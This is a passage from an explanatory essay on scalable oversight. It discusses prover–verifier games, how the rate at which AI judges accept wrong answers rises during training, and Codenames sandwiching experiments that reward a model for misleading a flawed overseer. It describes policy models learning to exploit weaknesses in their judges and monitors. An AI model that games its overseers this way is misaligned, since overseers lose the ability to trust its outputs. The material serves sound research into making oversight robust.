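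The same comparison would help with *prover–verifier games*, in which researchers alternate between training a model that writes solutions and training a model that checks them. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) reports that a prover rewarded for convincing wrong solutions had more difficulty producing them in later rounds of training. The verifier may have improved, or the later prover may have been weaker. Scoring each round's solutions with the verifiers from other rounds would separate the two explanations.

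Researchers can't return human judges to how they were before they practised, and the new answers don't exist until training ends. They therefore have to assign some judges at random to practise and keep the rest in reserve without practice.

The table also favours the new judge. Training selected the new answers for their success with the old judge, so they may exploit weaknesses that the new judge doesn't share. Wang found some evidence of this by showing a Llama judge the wrong answers that the Qwen judges had accepted. Answers selected for success with the weakest Qwen judge hardly raised the Llama judge's false acceptance rate, or even lowered it, while those selected for success with the stronger ones raised it somewhat. Zhou, however, found that wrong answers did carry over between families of judges, and that three judges who all had to agree still accepted 55% of them.

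A fairer test is to train a fresh copy of the old policy model against each judge for the same number of steps. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) proposes a related check, freezing the verifier after joint training and continuing to train the prover against it. High accuracy during joint training may only mean that the verifier relies on some accidental feature of the prover's wrong messages. Further training can remove that feature from the prover's messages, and the verifier's accuracy then falls.

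### What frozen answers can't test

A frozen set contains the mistakes a model makes now. If a judge approves 5% of them, her false acceptance rate is 5%, but training rewards the model for making the mistakes she approves more often. The frozen test doesn't measure how easily training can make those mistakes common.

In Wang's results, the 7B Qwen judge was the best before training at telling the smaller policy model's right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.885. At a threshold where it accepted 80% of right answers, it accepted 16% of wrong ones before training and 47% between steps 101 and 150. The other judges ended between 76% and 99%, so the frozen test did give some idea of which judges would accept fewer wrong answers during training. Across the 12 pairings, a higher AUC before training went with a smaller rise in false acceptance (a rank correlation of −0.69). But two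 judges with nearly the same AUC, Llama 8B and OLMo-2 7B, started at 28% and 27% and ended at 76% and 89%.

Wang mainly asked whether false acceptance depends on the judge's own ability or on the gap in ability between judge and policy model. In one planned comparison, the false acceptance rate of the judge with the larger lead over its policy model had covered half the distance to 100% after about 26 steps, compared with 90 steps for a stronger judge with a smaller lead. This is evidence against the gap as the explanation, but 12 pairings are too few to separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's ability. The study also provides little evidence about judges weaker than the model they oversee, because the only judge smaller than its policy model could solve about as many of the problems.

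The judge that is more accurate on fixed answers can be the worse choice for training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compares rule-based programs with models as checkers of mathematical answers. The models were more accurate on fixed answers but more vulnerable to exploitation when a policy model trained against them.

One way to test for this is to reward the policy model for misleading the judge, an approach called *incentivised reward hacking*. In one set of sandwiching experiments, a language model learned to give clues in a simplified version of the game Codenames. A good clue leads a guesser to pick as many of six good words as possible before picking one of four bad ones. The overseer was a short program that estimated how well each clue would do, and a deliberate flaw made it ignore two of the bad words. In some runs, the model earned an extra reward for the gap between this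 overseer's score and the score a flawless overseer would have given.

| Protocol | Good words guessed after ordinary training | Good words guessed with the extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer alone | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| Consultancy (the model lists the words its clue is meant for) | 2.70 | 2.35 |
| Critic (a second model names bad words that the guesser might pick) | 2.95 | 2.87 |

After ordinary training, the three protocols look almost equally good. With the extra reward, the unaided overseer's true results fell by more than a third, while its own estimate fell only from 4.22 to 4.00. The critic protocol's results barely changed, because the critic pointed out bad words that the overseer would have ignored. When the researchers instead made the overseer underestimate the danger of some bad words even after the critic named them, the critic protocol's result fell from 2.60 to 2.40.

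These numbers come from single training runs. The researchers also designed the protocols to compensate for particular flaws in the overseer, so the critic's success was partly a result of that design. Human judges have flaws that nobody has listed in advance. The extra reward could help to find those flaws, but only on tasks where the researchers can supply correct labels throughout training.
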